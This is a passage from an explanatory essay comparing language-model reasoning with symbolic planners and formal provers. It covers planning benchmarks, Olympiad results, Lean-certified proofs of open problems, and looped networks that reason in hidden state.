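Kambhampati's group tested this view on its own problems soon after OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, found that it solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the Mystery problems, with no help from a checker. Two years of progress on these tests look like this:

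| System | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 35% | 0.2% |
| o1-preview alone | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | – | 33.3% |
| Gemini-3-flash alone | – | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a planner | – | 100% |
| Fast Downward, an ordinary planner | 100% | 100% |

The original problems had at most five blocks. On 110 harder ones, which needed at least 20 moves, o1-preview's success rate fell to 23.6%. It also recognised only 27 of 100 impossible problems as impossible, and wrote a full, necessarily faulty, plan for 54 of them.

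Adding a checker recovered most of the accuracy that o1-preview lost on the longer problems. It solved 98.2% of them within seven rounds of the LLM-Modulo loop, at a total cost of $139 instead of $52. The planner Fast Downward took about an eighth of a second per problem on the original tests, running on a personal computer. There was no practical reason to use o1-preview for problems already written in a planner's language.

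### Models that match the planners

A year later this had begun to change. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared language models with planners on 360 new tasks in eight domains. Some tasks had hundreds of blocks and plans of more than a thousand steps. The models had one attempt at each task and no tools, while the planners had 30 minutes and one processor core.

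| System | Tasks solved | Tasks solved with all names scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best single planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA, an older planner | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The small drop in Gemini's score is strong evidence against the idea that language models only recall plans. Gemini's chain of thought shows that it often recognised a famous puzzle, such as Blocksworld, despite the scrambled names. But it never recognised four of the eight domains, and on those it solved only seven fewer tasks than it did with the original names.

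Gemini's lead over the planners is less secure. The researchers tested three planners with different strengths, and anyone can run all three. Using the best planner in each domain solves 253 tasks, eight more than Gemini. Gemini also needed far more computing power, and planners can guarantee the shortest plan, which no language model can. Still, the comparison shows that a trained model can carry out long plans without a separate reasoning component, which Kambhampati and colleagues had said was impossible.

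A checker is still needed. Gemini failed on about a third of the tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues relied on VAL to identify the valid plans.

Some recent models still gain a lot from a planner. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, had language models write each problem for a planner in PDDL, the standard planning language, and revise it up to four times. GPT-5.4 went from 33% to 100% on Mystery Blocksworld and from 49% to 100% on Logistics. Gemini-3-flash stayed at about 97% on both. GPT-5.4's low scores without the planner may be due as much to how the researchers ran it as to its ability, since it averaged 28% alone on the four planning tests while the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77%.

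The planner helped GPT-5.4 little or not at all on scheduling. On trip planning, the model scored 5.3% alone and 3.3% with the planner. Both scores were low partly because the benchmark counts a day of travel as a day in both cities, while OpenAI's models tend to count it only in the first. A planner can't correct that misunderstanding. Translating a problem for a planner can also make a model fail where it would have succeeded alone. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, Gemini-2.5-flash solved 78% of the hard problems alone but only 20% when it had to write them out for a planner.

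### Two years at the Mathematical Olympiad

Mathematics offers a similar comparison. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems, worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours.

In 2024 Google DeepMind presented two systems built around formal reasoning. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms. A language model suggested steps, Lean checked them, and reinforcement learning made the successful ones more likely. In AlphaGeometry 2, a language model suggested points and lines to add to a diagram, and a symbolic engine deduced what followed from them.

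In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each used a general language model that read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, with no formal checker.

| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Gemini Deep Think (2025) | OpenAI's experimental model (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 of 42 | 35 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Standard reached | Silver, one point below gold | Gold | Gold |
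| Time | Seconds for the geometry problem, up to three days for others | The students' time limit | The students' time limit |
| People's part | Translated the problems into formal language by hand; two mathematicians marked the proofs | Supplied worked solutions to other problems and general advice; the Olympiad's markers graded the proofs | Three former medallists graded the proofs |

The change of method removed the translation step and reduced the time from days to hours, but it also meant that humans had to judge the proofs again. Lean had guaranteed that AlphaProof's proofs were valid, whereas in 2025 experts had to check them by reading them. Checking proofs this way is easy enough for six school problems with known solutions.

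The higher scores in 2025 show that a general model no longer needed a formal component to reach this level. They don't prove that English is a better medium for proofs than Lean, because the problems differed between the two years and the 2025 models were newer and probably used a great deal of computing power. No system in either year solved the hard combinatorics problems, which involve counting and arrangement.

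### Proofs of open problems

A research problem may have no answer key, and few people may be able to follow a long proof. Lean came back into use in 2026 for this reason, mostly to check what language models had found. On 1 August OpenAI published 249 pages with ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, each came with a Lean proof that anyone could recheck on a computer.

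In September an internal OpenAI model proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that a flow that starts smooth can break down. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the proof cost millions of dollars and used roughly 10,000 agents (copies of the model) at once. According to The Next Web, they took about 88 hours, which adds up to about a hundred years of work for a single agent.

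OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes proof on a press call before anyone outside the company could examine it. It then released a paper and a Lean version, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports. The language model found the argument, and Lean lets outsiders verify it without trusting OpenAI or following every line.

*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports that on 23 November Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the famous P ≠ NP problem. The problem concerns two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are efficient methods for computing the determinant of a large grid, but since the 1970s nobody had found one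 for the permanent or shown that none exists. The proofs show that none exists for ordinary numbers, because the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any power of the grid's size. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". Both proofs come with Lean versions, so here too the language model supplied the ideas and Lean checked them.

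Both sides of the dispute can cite these proofs. Language models, not hand-built provers, found the arguments, as Sutton's lesson would predict. But a sound outside checker then certified them, as Kambhampati and colleagues recommended. If the agents also consulted Lean while searching, their method was even closer to the LLM-Modulo loop, but we can't tell from a finished certificate whether they did.

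Lean also has a version of Logic-LM's translation problem. It checks that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that those definitions express what mathematicians meant. If the Lean definition of the permanent contained a wrong sign, Lean would still accept a valid proof, but of a different theorem. The Next Web observes that OpenAI's published text on Navier–Stokes narrows the claim made on the press call, and human readers have to notice such differences. This takes much less work than checking a proof, since an expert who could never work through hundreds of pages of argument can read the statement and its definitions.

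### Reasoning inside the network

Some researchers pass a model's internal activations, or hidden state, through the same layers repeatedly before the model produces any output. The intermediate results stay in the hidden state instead of being written out as a chain of thought.

The best-known result of 2025 came from Wang, Li and colleagues in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. Their network has 27 million parameters, arranged in two modules that pass information back and forth. One updates slowly and is meant to handle abstract planning, while the other updates quickly and handles details. The network scored higher than some far larger language models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. Its score was 40.3%.

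The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, then tested which parts of the design mattered. The network scored 32% on a set of hidden puzzles. When the foundation replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score changed by only a few points. Most of the benefit came from a simpler feature, an outer loop in which the network repeatedly revised its answer. The network had also trained on the example grids of the puzzles used to test it, though not on their answers, and it learned little from other puzzles.

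The network handles only the kinds of puzzles it was trained on and can't process a question in English, so the result may not carry over to language models. Hidden reasoning is also harder to check, and better scores wouldn't change that. A person or a program can inspect a written chain of thought for the step where it went wrong, but a looped network leaves only its answer to check.
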